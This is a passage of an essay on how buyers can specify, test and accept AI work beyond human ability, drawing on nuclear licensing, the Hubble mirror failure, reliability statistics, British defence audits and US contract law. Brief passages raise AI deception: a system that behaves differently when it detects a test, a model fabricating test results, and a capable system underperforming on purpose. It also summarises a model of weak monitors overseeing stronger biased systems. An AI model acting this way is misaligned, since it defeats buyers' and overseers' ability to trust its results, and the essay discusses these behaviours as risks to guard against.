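In the early 1990s, manufacturers asked the NRC to approve reactor designs with some parts unfinished. Control technology was changing so fast that a design fixed then would be out of date before the plant was built, and the final pipe stresses depended on components that nobody had bought yet. In *Use of Design Acceptance Criteria During 10 CFR Part 52 Design Certification* (1992), NRC staff proposed to approve these parts through "design acceptance criteria", which set the limits the finished design must meet, the procedures for completing it later and the methods for checking it. The staff expected to need them for piping, radiation shielding, control rooms and digital control systems.

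For a control room, the staff would specify a minimum set of alarms, displays and controls at the start. The rest would be checked in stages. In the first stage, the company would have to assemble a design team with stated qualifications and write procedures for analysing the operators' tasks and trying out prototypes. Later stages would include tests with people at the controls.

NRC staff required the criteria to be tight enough that no further detail that satisfied them could change the conclusion that the design was safe. The staff also wanted to limit such criteria to areas where technology was changing fast or where information about the finished plant was not yet available. They warned that even if NRC and the company agreed early on that the design met a criterion, opponents could contest it at a hearing just before the plant was due to run.

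Orders for superhuman work will often need criteria like these, since the buyer can't know what design an AI system will produce. But NRC could say what a good design team looks like because people had designed control rooms before. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate how much a good record proves when there is nothing else to go on. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and nobody had any prior idea how reliable it was, the probability that it succeeds next time is

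(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes and no failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next job will succeed. That is high enough for many purposes but far too low for a reactor's controls. The calculation also assumes that the next job resembles the previous ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no convincing way to measure this resemblance.

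### One instrument for the Hubble mirror

A plan of the same kind failed for the Hubble Space Telescope. The telescope went into orbit in April 1990 and could not focus properly. It was supposed to gather 70% of a star's light within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds, but that much light spread over a radius of 0.7 arcseconds. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traced the fault to the main mirror, which its manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished very precisely but to the wrong shape.

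A full ground test would have measured the whole telescope at the required accuracy. It would have needed a large flat mirror, and probably an even larger curved one to check the flat one, and would have cost about as much as the telescope's optical assembly. NASA accepted a plan to test the telescope's own two mirrors separately and assemble them with great care.

The main mirror was hard to test directly because its curve was not part of a sphere. Perkin-Elmer used a null corrector as an optical template. This instrument shapes a beam of light so that a correct mirror looks spherical to the optician. The argument for compliance required both that the mirror matched the template and that the template was right. Perkin-Elmer repeatedly checked the match to within 0.014 of a wavelength of the test light, which was better than the contract required. For the template's accuracy, it relied on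 setting two small mirrors and a lens at the right distances to within 0.01 mm.

The lens was 1.3 mm out of place, 130 times the tolerance. NASA's investigators could not find the records but reconstructed the likely cause. Technicians set the distance by reflecting light from the end of a measuring rod, through a hole in a cap. Some of the cap's non-reflective coating had chipped off, and the light bounced off the cap instead of the rod. When the investigators repeated the procedure, they found the mistake easy to make. With the lens at the wrong distance, the adjusting screws would not reach far enough, so somebody added spacers. Perkin-Elmer had designed the instrument so that its staff could remeasure the distances at any time, but the longer rod for Hubble did not fit into the assembled instrument, and nobody remeasured the distances.

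Two other instruments revealed the error. One imitated a perfect mirror and should have produced a clean pattern under the null corrector. The pattern was distorted every time, which the staff blamed on the imitation mirror. Perkin-Elmer also measured the finished mirror with a different null corrector, made only of lenses. This measurement showed that the mirror had the wrong shape, but the staff dismissed it because they considered the instrument less precise.

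The other instruments were less precise than the main one, but precise enough to detect the mirror's error of about 0.4 of a wavelength. The investigators found that the lens instrument was accurate to 0.02 of a wavelength and the imitation mirror to 0.14. Perkin-Elmer's engineers called the main instrument "certified" and the others "uncertified", although nobody had defined the terms and the investigators found no record of a certification. Managers also believed that only a test as accurate as the specification was worth running, so they rejected simple tests that would have caught a gross error.

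This mistake is easy to repeat with superhuman work. An engineer may be able to estimate the lift of an AI-designed aircraft wing to within 20%, even if they could not have designed the wing themselves. That estimate is enough to reveal that the lift is wrong by half, though not to show that the wing meets a 1% tolerance. Crude checks are most useful when they share nothing with the main one. Perkin-Elmer used the same instrument to guide the polishing and to verify the result, so the instrument's error was polished into the glass and the final test could not detect it. A buyer who accepts AI work using the same automatic grader that the supplier used in training would have the same problem.

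NASA had a better cross-check available. On its instructions, Perkin-Elmer had hired Eastman Kodak to make a spare mirror, which Kodak tested with two instruments of different designs. The investigators had good reason to believe that the spare was the right shape, but nobody used it or Kodak's instruments to check Perkin-Elmer's work.

The bad readings also never reached anyone who would have understood them. Some of the staff who took them were worried, but the concern stayed within their division. Quality inspectors were not experts in optics, had no access to important areas and reported to the project manager, whose project was late and over budget. Most test procedures did not say what result to expect. A verification plan can deal with part of this with little extra work. It can state beforehand what each instrument should show if the product is good, and name someone outside the project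 who must explain any other reading before work continues.

### What a run of successes proves

Many requirements concern a rate of success, and a buyer can test those by repeated trials. Suppose the buyer runs n trials and accepts the system only if all of them succeed. If each trial succeeds with probability R, independently of the rest, the system passes with probability Rⁿ. To claim reliability R at confidence C, the buyer needs enough trials that a system no better than R would pass with probability at most 1 − C:

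Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, and therefore n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, the formula gives 298.07, so the buyer needs 299 trials. For 99.9% reliability, the buyer needs 2,995. At 95% confidence, the number of trials is always close to three divided by the failure rate the buyer will tolerate. A buyer who can run only twenty trials, because each one is a large piece of work, can't claim more than 86% reliability at that confidence even if all twenty succeed.

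The 95% describes the test, not the chance that an accepted system meets the requirement. Suppose 100 suppliers each offer a system, and 90 of those systems succeed slightly less than 99% of the time while the other ten succeed 99.9% of the time. On average, about 4.5 of the 90 and 7.4 of the ten will pass the test. More than a third of the accepted systems will then fall short of the requirement, because most of the systems offered fell short of it.

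The buyer's risk is the chance of accepting a system that falls short, and the supplier's risk is the chance of having a good one rejected. With 299 trials and no failures allowed, the buyer's risk is at most 5%, but the supplier's can be high. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials fails a tenth as often as the contract allows, yet its chance of passing is only 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 74%. A supplier facing a 26% chance of undeserved rejection will raise the price or not bid.

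The buyer can reduce that risk without accepting more bad systems, by allowing a few failures and running more trials. The buyer's risk is 5% in each row:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a system failing once in 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The contract has to set these numbers, and the number of attempts, before the trials begin. The Army gave the Wrights three attempts at each test. If a buyer allowed three attempts at the 299-trial test, a system that succeeds 99% of the time would have about a 14% chance of passing instead of 5%.

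### A billion to one

Aircraft regulators want fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. An aircraft has many systems that must meet this target. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even one system that only just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Two papers from 1993 explain why no amount of practical testing can show that software is this reliable. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. It has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. With n copies running at once, the expected time until r of them have failed is

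D = (mean time to failure) × r / n

A tester with one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, and a single failure is very weak evidence of the failure rate.

Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem from what an observer is entitled to believe. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer had no earlier evidence about it, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

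t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours of testing without a failure give only even odds that the system will run another thousand without one. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of testing. Someone who tests for a thousand hours and claims a million without failure is relying almost entirely on what they believed before the test. Evidence of a good development process can support that belief, but Littlewood and Strigini judge that it adds much less than the claim requires.

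Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap either. The faults that show up most often get fixed first, and the rest rarely show up. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the mean time to failure the program had reached. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each fix can also introduce a new fault.

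Engineers often make reliable hardware by duplicating unreliable parts, and some have tried this with programs. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But independence is hard to show. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. A tester who took this as proof of independence would estimate three system failures in 100 million hours, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

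The assumption of independence has also failed in practice. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others, so that several teams' programs are likely to fail on the same ones. A majority vote among AI models probably deserves even less trust, since many of them were trained on much the same text.

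Later authors reached similar conclusions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

The guidelines for certifying airliner software already avoided such claims when the two 1993 papers came out. They set no numerical requirements for software errors, because no method of estimating them was trustworthy enough, and specified good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini consider this insufficient, because it gives no evidence that the software is as reliable as the aircraft needs. They prefer to design the rest of the system so that safety does not depend on such high reliability.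 Guidelines for the British nuclear industry did this by not allowing anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Testing that claim takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which may be feasible. The rest of the protection has to come from separate mechanisms, preferably simple ones that work in a different way. A company that lets an AI system control a chemical plant could likewise fit a mechanical valve that opens at a set pressure, so that the AI system would not have to be nearly perfect.

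### Where AI work strains the arithmetic

Butler and Finelli describe one case in which the full test is practical. If a system receives only one input a month in use, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the billion-to-one test takes 16 days. Suppliers can also speed up the testing of many AI systems by running thousands of copies at once, but the tester still has to decide whether each answer is correct. For superhuman work, checking an answer can take far longer than producing it, and a failure that nobody recognises is counted as a success.

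The formulas also require independent trials. Suppose a test of 300 tasks consists of 30 problems, each in ten different wordings, and the system solves either all ten versions of a problem or none. The buyer has then run only 30 independent trials. If the system gets everything right, the result supports a reliability of about 90%, not the 99% that 300 independent trials would support. Reworded copies are easy to spot, but in a field the buyer doesn't understand, two tasks that look unrelated may depend on the same trick.

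The trials must also include the same kinds of task as the real work, in the same proportions. If one use in fifty involves a kind of task that the trials omit, and the system always fails at it, the system's reliability in use is at most 98%, however many trials it passes. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one site to the other. A buyer of a new capability has no record of how people use it, and the mix of tasks will probably shift as users learn what the system can do. The trials also stop being representative if the system can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently.

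Finally, the system must stay the same. A supplier may replace the model behind a service, change its instructions or give it new tools, and trials of the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that after even a single repair, the only way to be confident that it did no harm is to run the program for a long time again.

Under the NRC's rules for changes to a plant, ordinary maintenance does not reopen a completed entry. The company must send a new notice if it finds a material error in the old one, if it makes an engineering change that affects the conclusion, or if it will check a repair by a significantly different method from the original. At Vogtle Unit 3, the company sent new notices for three entries. A contract for AI work could list the changes that reopen acceptance in the same way. The list would have to be stricter, because an engineer can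 usually work out which parts of a plant a new valve affects, and nobody can yet do that reliably for a retrained model. The buyer should run the trials again unless the supplier can show what a change did not affect.

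## What causes acceptance disputes, and who bears the loss?

Some disputes start because the work falls short of the contract, and others because the work meets the contract but the buyer finds that it specified the wrong thing. British auditors once counted how often each happened to the Ministry of Defence, a large and experienced buyer.

### Forty defence projects

Between 1993 and 1998, the ministry accepted 78 projects worth at least £10 million each. For its report *Accepting equipment off-contract and into service* (2000), the National Audit Office sent questionnaires to the managers of 43 randomly chosen projects from this group and received 40 usable replies. It also studied six purchases in depth.

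At the time, the ministry accepted equipment in two stages. Procurement staff first decided whether it met the contract. The army, navy or air force then decided whether it met the Staff Requirement, the document that set out what the service needed. These stages roughly corresponded to verification and validation.

Only 40% of the equipment fully met the Staff Requirement when the ministry accepted it from the supplier. In a third of the contracts, the acceptance criteria did not fully reflect that requirement, so a supplier could pass every agreed test and still not deliver what the service had asked for. More than half of the managers had trouble demonstrating some aspect of performance, most often reliability or behaviour in particular environmental conditions. Most of the projects (90% in the summary, 85% in the main text) went through further trials before entering service, and problems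 emerged in 40% of those trials.

In these figures, a trivial shortfall counts the same as a serious one, and the figures come from the ministry's own project managers, who had some reason to judge generously. But the ministry had been testing weapons for decades, so a first-time buyer of superhuman work should not expect to do better.

When a contract requires less than the buyer needs, the buyer can bear the loss. The ministry ordered the Type 996 ship's radar in 1983 against an outline specification, which the supplier met. But the radar fell short of the Staff Requirement for tracking objects and was out of action too often. The ministry expected to spend £45.1 million fixing these problems, and it had no claim against the supplier, which had delivered what it promised.

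A contract for portable army bridges had a different fault. Some of the documents it cited contradicted it. One passage required a 32-metre bridge to carry one tank at a time, while another required tanks to be able to cross 30.5 metres apart, which could put two on the bridge at once. The ministry dropped the second requirement. That did no harm here, but such contradictions generally let the supplier choose the requirement it prefers.

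The contract for the Challenger II tank rightly specified a level of reliability, but it provided for the wrong test, a production acceptance test carried out by the supplier. The tanks passed that test and then failed the ministry's own reliability trial by a wide margin. The ministry concluded that it could not reject them, because they had passed the test named in the contract.

The Sea King rescue helicopter passed its trials because the test pilots put the adjustable seat near the middle of its range, where they found nothing wrong with the autopilot. Service pilots moved the seat forward and up to see out better, and in that position they could accidentally knock the controls and switch off the autopilot. The people who test an AI system are also likely to be better at using it than the people who will rely on it.

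### Concessions and provisos

A buyer who has waited years for equipment rarely rejects it. When equipment did not meet the Staff Requirement, the ministry commonly accepted it with either a concession or a proviso. Under a concession, the supplier no longer had to meet the requirement. Under a proviso, the ministry listed the shortfall for later repair, often at the supplier's expense. The ministry granted concessions in about half of these cases and required the supplier to make repairs in the other half.

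A concession can be the right decision. The barrel of the AS90 gun was supposed to last 2,500 full-charge firings, a figure the ministry had copied from earlier guns. Newer propellants wore the barrel out after about half as many. The army judged this enough, and the ministry was already planning to replace most of the barrels with longer ones. Pass marks for work that nobody has done before will often be poor guesses too, and a contract should specify how the parties can revise them.

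The contract should also set a price for each concession, where the buyer accepts work that doesn't meet the specification. On the second Trident submarine, Britain's Ministry of Defence granted more than 1,000 major concessions one at a time and kept no record of what each was worth. It eventually got £250,000 off the price, less than £250 per concession.

Provisos let the buyer start using the equipment early. The navy accepted the helicopter carrier HMS Ocean with a list of unfinished work, and a few months later, before its trials were over, it was delivering emergency relief to Honduras and Nicaragua. But provisos are easy to leave unresolved. The Rapier air defence system entered service with 88 of them. Only 51 had been cleared by the time of the audit, and the supplier disputed its liability for some of the others. The ministry did better with the army bridges, which could launch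 by accident when half-built. It took no deliveries and made no stage payments until the supplier had demonstrated a solution.

A buyer can also weaken its claim for compensation by using a product before accepting it. The Royal Air Force urgently needed to train crews for its TriStar aircraft and began using a new flight simulator before accepting it. When the Ministry of Defence wanted compensation for a ten-month delay, the supplier replied that the air force had already benefited from the simulator. A company that acts on an AI system's results while still deciding whether to accept them could face the same argument.

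### Eight helicopters that met the contract

In July 1995 the ministry decided that eight of the 14 Chinook helicopters it was buying from Boeing should be an enhanced version, the Mk3, with longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation. The eight were for special forces and were to cost £259 million, with the first six due in November 1998. The National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) describes what went wrong.

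The displays for the new systems turned out not to fit in the existing cockpit. The Dutch air force had Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the ministry could not afford that, so it chose to combine the old instruments with the new displays. This combination depended on software, and before the helicopters could enter service, the ministry had to show that the software behind the flight instruments met British defence standards.

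The contract did not require anyone to analyse the code and its documentation against those standards. The ministry had expected to rely on a simpler argument, that the cockpit was safe because it was based on the Dutch one. That argument failed because no other helicopter had this mixture of instruments.

Boeing had delivered all eight aircraft by December 2001, and they met or exceeded the contract. The ministry accepted them but could not use them. Pilots could fly them only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where they could find their way by sight. One of the main avionics contractors later offered access to some of the software data, but analysing it would have been slow and expensive. The analysis might also have failed, because the older code was not suited to the methods the analysts needed.

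The ministry had listed 100 essential features, but the contract delivered 55. For most of the other 45, auditors could find no record of why nobody had ordered them.

The ministry spent years on a project called Fix to Field, which was meant to make the helicopters usable as they were. In March 2007 it gave up and decided to convert them to the older Mk2 standard. It had not asked Boeing what this would cost or how long it would take, and the estimate rose by 70%, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009). In 2008 the National Audit Office put the total cost of the eight helicopters at about £422 million. FlightGlobal reported that deliveries would run from mid-2009 through 2010, starting more than ten years late. In the meantime, British troops in Afghanistan had fewer helicopters and made more journeys by road, which was more dangerous.

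The ministry bore the loss because Boeing had kept its promises. Members of Parliament on the committee blamed the decision to buy the aircraft without securing access to the source code. A contract has to require the supplier to deliver evidence that the work is sound, and set acceptance criteria for that evidence. It should name the documents and data, the people who may examine them, the method they will use and the result that counts as a pass. The buyer has to settle these terms before signing, because a supplier who has already been paid has little reason to hand over its secrets.

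Even a right of access would not have been enough if the code could not be analysed, as an earlier Chinook had shown. In the early 1990s the ministry upgraded 32 helicopters to the Mk2 standard, with a new computer to control the flow of fuel to the engines. According to the National Audit Office, a specialist firm set out to check the computer's code line by line but stopped after 18% of it, because the way the program was written made a full check by that method impossible. By then the firm had found 21 anomalies of the most serious kind and 154 of the next most serious. The equipment's designers reviewed the anomalies and said that none made the helicopter unsafe. The ministry's test centre at Boscombe Down refused to recommend the helicopter for service until the software was rewritten.

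The ministry flew the Mk2 anyway, but at first limited its total weight to 18,000 kilograms, light enough to fly on one engine. This is conditional acceptance, in which the buyer takes the work but restricts its use so that a failure does less harm. The limit would help only if the software failed on one engine at a time. The ministry soon relaxed the limit for loads slung underneath, which a crew could drop in an emergency, and removed it in 1998 after the manufacturer had improved the software. In June 1994, a Mk2 had crashed on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board, and the cause is still disputed.

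A buyer of superhuman work could test its checking method on a small sample before ordering the rest. If an AI system is to write a million lines of control software, the buyer's analysts will learn from the first thousand whether they can check code written that way.

### When the order was impossible

In the Chinook case everyone knew a safe cockpit was possible, but a supplier of superhuman work may fail because nobody could have succeeded. US courts have dealt with such failures many times, mainly in contracts for military and scientific equipment. As a rule, a supplier who promises a result must deliver it or pay. The courts excuse a supplier when performance proves impossible, or too expensive to make commercial sense, unless the supplier had taken on that risk.

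The leading case in the supplier's favour is *R.M. Hollingshead Corp. v. United States* (1953). In 1948 the US Public Health Service ordered about 108,000 gallons of DDT insecticide concentrate in five-gallon metal drums. The concentrate had to stay clear for a year, but it reacted with the metal and went cloudy, and the government withheld more than $28,400. To decide whether the company had a case, Judge Madden of the Court of Claims assumed its account was true. By that account, the company had prepared the concentrate properly, and neither side had known that it could not stay clear in metal. The court let the claim go ahead. The government had specified both the metal drums and the clarity requirement, and it stopped buying the concentrate in metal containers.

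Both of those requirements were reasonable, but nobody could meet them together. A buyer of superhuman work runs this risk with every requirement it adds, because no earlier product has met them all.

The result was different when the supplier had written the specification. In *Austin Co. v. United States* (1963), Austin had declared the government's specifications unworkable and substituted its own, which turned out to be unworkable too. The court held that by promising to perform under its own specifications, Austin had taken the risk that nobody could meet them.

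In *United States v. Wegematic Corp.* (1966), a company had promoted its computer as "a truly revolutionary system" but never delivered it, citing basic engineering difficulties. Judge Henry Friendly saw no reason why a buyer should bear the risk that a promised breakthrough does not happen. He reasoned that a buyer may reasonably suppose that it has already happened, or that the maker guarantees it will. The company had to pay damages for the delay and for the buyer's extra cost of getting a computer elsewhere.

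The fourth case is the closest to an order for superhuman work. The US Air Force had a rocket-sled track in the New Mexico desert, about seven miles long, whose rails had to be almost perfectly straight. Surveyors had fixed its reference line to within about one arc second, or about a seventh of a millimetre sideways over the 30 metres between neighbouring bench marks. The Air Force wanted greater accuracy than anyone had achieved outdoors. It invited seven firms to propose a method, and only J. A. Maurer, Inc. replied. The firm's expert, a Dr Woodson, was said to be second only to one Dutch scientist in his field. He proposed to align the track with laser light, using a tube to shield the light from the desert air. Maurer agreed to do the work in four months for $31,943.

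The equipment was accurate to 0.012 arc seconds on a 55-foot indoor test track, but nothing the firm tried outdoors kept the air in the tube still enough. By March 1966 the firm claimed to have spent $61,000. Woodson thought another $10,000 or $20,000 would solve the problem, but the firm dismissed him. The Air Force ended the contract in November and later recovered what it had already paid.

Judge Nichols, writing for the Court of Claims, left open whether the survey had been impossible, holding that it made no difference. A supplier with superior expertise who asks to use its own method, and gets permission, implicitly guarantees that it can overcome any technical difficulties. Nichols added that two parties of equal expertise who agree on an impossible method may sometimes share the loss.

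In *Foster Wheeler Corp. v. United States* (1975), the US Navy wanted ship's boilers that could withstand severe shock, and it required the maker to show this by a mathematical analysis. The Navy's requirement proved impossible to meet, and the court found for the maker. To decide who had taken the risk, the court considered which side had the greater expertise and which had taken the lead in writing the specification and promoting a particular design. A buyer who demands a particular kind of proof, as the Navy did, may be asking for something impossible, even if a product that would work in practice could be made.

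| Case | What the buyer ordered | Who chose the specification or method | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollingshead | DDT concentrate that stays clear in metal drums | Government | Government, on the facts alleged |
| Austin | Equipment built to rewritten specifications | Supplier | Supplier |
| Wegematic | A "revolutionary" computer | Supplier | Supplier |
| J. A. Maurer | A track survey better than one arc second | Government set the aim, supplier the method | Supplier |
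| Foster Wheeler | Boilers shown by analysis to withstand shock | Government | Government |

A buyer can also take on the risk later without noticing. The British ministry routinely approved the drawings of its ships during construction. On five minehunters, the crane that lifted a small unmanned submarine back on board worked badly in high seas. Because the builder had followed drawings and standards that the ministry had approved, the ministry had to pay for new cranes. If an AI system submits a plan that the buyer cannot judge, the buyer would do better to acknowledge receiving it than to approve it.

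In the 1960s, Cuneo and Crowell, lawyers in private practice who specialised in government contracts, objected in *Impossibility of Performance* to putting the whole risk on the supplier. They wrote that Congress and the Defense Department were pressing for fixed prices even on research. Contracts that repaid the supplier's costs and added a fee had made up 38% of the value of defence awards in early 1961, and the department wanted to cut that share to 12.3% by 1965. The government had so much more bargaining power that a supplier often had to accept its terms. Cuneo and Crowell thought it was no solution to tell such a supplier that it had "gambled and lost", as an appeals board had done.

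Their point about fixed prices is a good one. Maurer's contract set one price for both an investigation of possible methods and the survey itself. If the Air Force had paid for the investigation first, and let either side stop after it, both would have learned that the tube did not work before Maurer promised a survey. The point about bargaining power fits Maurer less well, since six of the seven firms had declined to bid and nobody forced the seventh to. In Nichols's view, ruling against Maurer would discourage firms from promising results in research contracts, while ruling for it would discourage officials from ever relying on a supplier's expertise.

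The principle is still law for federal contracts because the appeals court that took over such cases in 1982 adopted the Court of Claims' decisions as binding precedent. In private contracts, which fall under state law, courts similarly ask whether both sides had assumed, as a basis for the deal, that the obstacle did not exist. An AI developer that advertises a model as able to do what no human can, and leaves the method to the model, looks much like Wegematic or Maurer. Its position is stronger if the buyer dictated the method or if the contract promises only an attempt.

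### After acceptance

Under the standard inspection clause in US federal contracts for goods, acceptance is conclusive, except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and anything else the contract provides. A latent defect is a fault that a reasonable inspection at the time would not have found. Acceptance is conclusive because the supplier needs a date after which it can treat the job as finished, and the buyer has had its chance to inspect. The cause of a fault is also harder to establish once the buyer has been using the product. When brakes failed on the British army's RB44 trucks, the supplier pointed out that the trucks had passed their trials, investigators found that some army units had been maintaining them incorrectly, and both sides ended up paying.

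This arrangement is harder to apply to superhuman work because it is unclear what counts as a reasonable inspection. If it means one that people can carry out, almost every serious fault in work beyond human understanding is latent, and acceptance settles very little. The developer would have to charge for indefinite liability. If it means an inspection by the best AI systems available, a buyer who did not hire a second system to look for errors might lose its claim. The contract can avoid this dispute by listing the checks the buyer will run. Any fault those checks could not have revealed would then count as latent for a stated number of years.

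The exception for fraud is also a poor fit. Suppose a model invents the results of a test it never ran, and nobody at the supplier knows. The buyer has been deceived but might struggle to prove that the supplier committed fraud. A contract could allow the buyer to reverse its acceptance whenever a result turns out to rest on fabricated evidence, even if the supplier didn't know.

A warranty keeps the supplier responsible for defects after acceptance. The British auditors found that just over a quarter of the projects had warranties, and the ministry had used the warranty in every one of those projects, mostly for minor defects. The warranties were most valuable when faults in a few vehicles led the supplier to repair the whole fleet. A warranty that works this way would suit AI work, where a single flaw in a model may have affected everything it produced. The buyer could require the developer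 to recheck all the work of a model version once someone finds a serious error in any of it.

Warranties work badly when many defects arrive at once. The supply ship RFA Fort Victoria arrived with some 13,000 defects, about half of them insignificant. The ministry spent the whole guarantee year dealing with them, so the ship entered service as the guarantee expired, and the ministry had to pay for whatever it found later. It had withheld £5 million of the price for repairs, but paid it to the shipbuilder by mistake and took months to recover it. An AI system can deliver far more work in a day than a buyer can check in a year, so the warranty on each part should start only once the buyer has been able to use it.

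Staged payment lets the buyer stop before it has paid for everything. The contract for the Spearfish torpedo required every torpedo to be tested in water. The ministry could withhold money until the torpedoes were reliable enough, both in each batch and overall, and production would stop if the results were bad. But the stages have to test what matters. Under the truck contract, the first ten vehicles went through trials before the ministry ordered the rest, and the brakes still failed. Stages also cause disputes if the buyer is vague about what the seller must do to earn the last payment, as John Harrison found with the Board of Longitude.

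### When the supplier is a company and the worker is a model

All these remedies work through money or reputation, so they act on the developer. A developer that could lose a retained payment has a reason to test its model more thoroughly, choose tasks more carefully and turn down work it doubts it can do.

Repair may be worth less than it is for a ship. A shipbuilder knows how to fix a leaking seal, but if the developer's staff do not understand the work either, they can only run the model again, and the new result needs as much checking as the old one. A refund may be worth very little. Answers in the physics test described earlier cost $3 on average, and getting $3 back will not help a company that built a factory relying on one. Compensation for such losses needs an express promise. Contracts often exclude consequential loss, meaning loss that follows indirectly from a defect. One British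 shipbuilder accepted that it had to repair the underside of a frigate but refused to pay for putting the ship in dock, arguing that this cost was consequential.

The model does not receive the payment. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, to AI systems. Kolt warns that the law's usual tools of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make decisions at great speed and scale and in ways nobody can interpret.

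Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, ask what incentives could do if an AI system behaves as though it had stable preferences. They assume that the person in charge does not know the system's preferences or abilities, and that the system can hide an ability but cannot fake one. Under these assumptions, passing an acceptance test shows that the system has at least the ability tested, but failing may show only that it preferred not to pass.

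Suppose a buyer uses a test score to set each system's spending limit. If more capable systems are less well aligned with the buyer, the buyer wants to give them lower limits, so a capable system would do badly on purpose to get a higher one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, in their model, such a buyer gains nothing from the test and might as well set one limit for every system. If more capable systems are better aligned, the limit can rise with the score, and no system benefits from doing badly.

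They also consider a weaker monitor that supervises a stronger system. Let the right action be a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The strong system knows θ but prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The monitor knows b but not θ, and has its own bias, w. If the system takes action a, the human loses (a − θ)². The human can give the monitor one of three powers.

With approval, the monitor either lets the system act freely or imposes a default action of ½, which gives the human an average loss of 1/12. With permissions, it chooses which actions the system may take. With rewards, it can change the system's incentives. A reward of −2(b − w)a makes the system choose θ + w, the action the monitor prefers, and the human loses w².

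Giving the monitor more power helps only if the monitor is less of a problem than the system. In one of their examples, the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the system's is either 0 or 0.3. With approval, the monitor lets the system act in both cases, so the human loses nothing when the system is unbiased and 0.09 when it is biased. With rewards, the loss is always 0.01. By their formulas, approval is best when the system is biased in fewer than about 9% of cases, permissions are best between 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above that.

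Bergemann and colleagues then design a set of rewards that leads the system to the right action even though the human knows only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. The monitor reports the system's bias, and the resulting reward cancels that bias. If the monitor misreports, the reward gives the system an incentive to take an extreme action, which would leave the monitor worse off than if it had told the truth.

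This result depends on the monitor seeing the strong system's bias perfectly and on the system responding exactly as its preferences predict. Bergemann and colleagues themselves call the setting oversimplified. In practice, the developer has most of the control over a model's preferences, through training. A buyer can approve or reject the work and sometimes limit what the system may do.

Buyers are also more likely to accept flawed work when the alternative is poor. In the model, the human's loss under the default is 1/12, and a monitor facing a worse default would approve more biased systems. The British auditors found that the ministry was more willing to grant concessions on equipment when the old system was so worn out that it could do very little. When no person can do the work, the alternative to accepting it may be going without. A buyer who wants to be free to reject the result should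 keep some tolerable way of managing without it, at least until the checks are finished.

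## When can a buyer check a result it could not have produced?

A buyer can fully check some results in less than a second, even though a data centre took days to produce them. Warranties and staged payments protect a buyer who has accepted work without fully checking it.

### One multiplication

In September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, found the two prime factors of RSA-896, a 270-digit number that cryptographers had set as a public challenge. Claude, the company's AI model, adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). According to Eisele (2026), *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing. That is an average of about 1,100 GPUs at once.

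*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number RSA-896 and its two factors, each 135 digits long. Multiplying the factors on paper takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications and many additions, but a laptop does it in well under a thousandth of a second. A reader with a calculator can check the last six digits. The factors end in 557919 and 513489, whose product is 286,485,269,391. The last six digits of that product, 269391, match the last six of RSA-896.

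A bug in Claude's code could have wasted the ten days, but multiplying the factors together would have exposed a wrong answer. The task was not superhuman, since LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* lists a 250-digit number that researchers factored in February 2020. But the same check would work for a number that only an AI system could factor.

Even here the criterion needs careful wording. "Two whole numbers whose product is N" would let the supplier deliver 1 and N, so the buyer has to specify that both numbers are greater than 1. If the buyer needs them to be prime, the criterion has to include that too, and a computer can check it quickly with a separate test.

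### A date and a position

The next month, Anthropic and Claude solved a historical puzzle whose answer was almost as easy to check. Many digital signatures rely on elliptic curves, equations whose properties make forgery hard. A US standard from 2000 listed a set of curves and the 160-bit seed used to generate each one. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). Some cryptographers suspected that the agency had chosen seeds that gave curves it could break. They had some reason to, because the NSA had put a backdoor in a random number generator (Cook, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, 2026).

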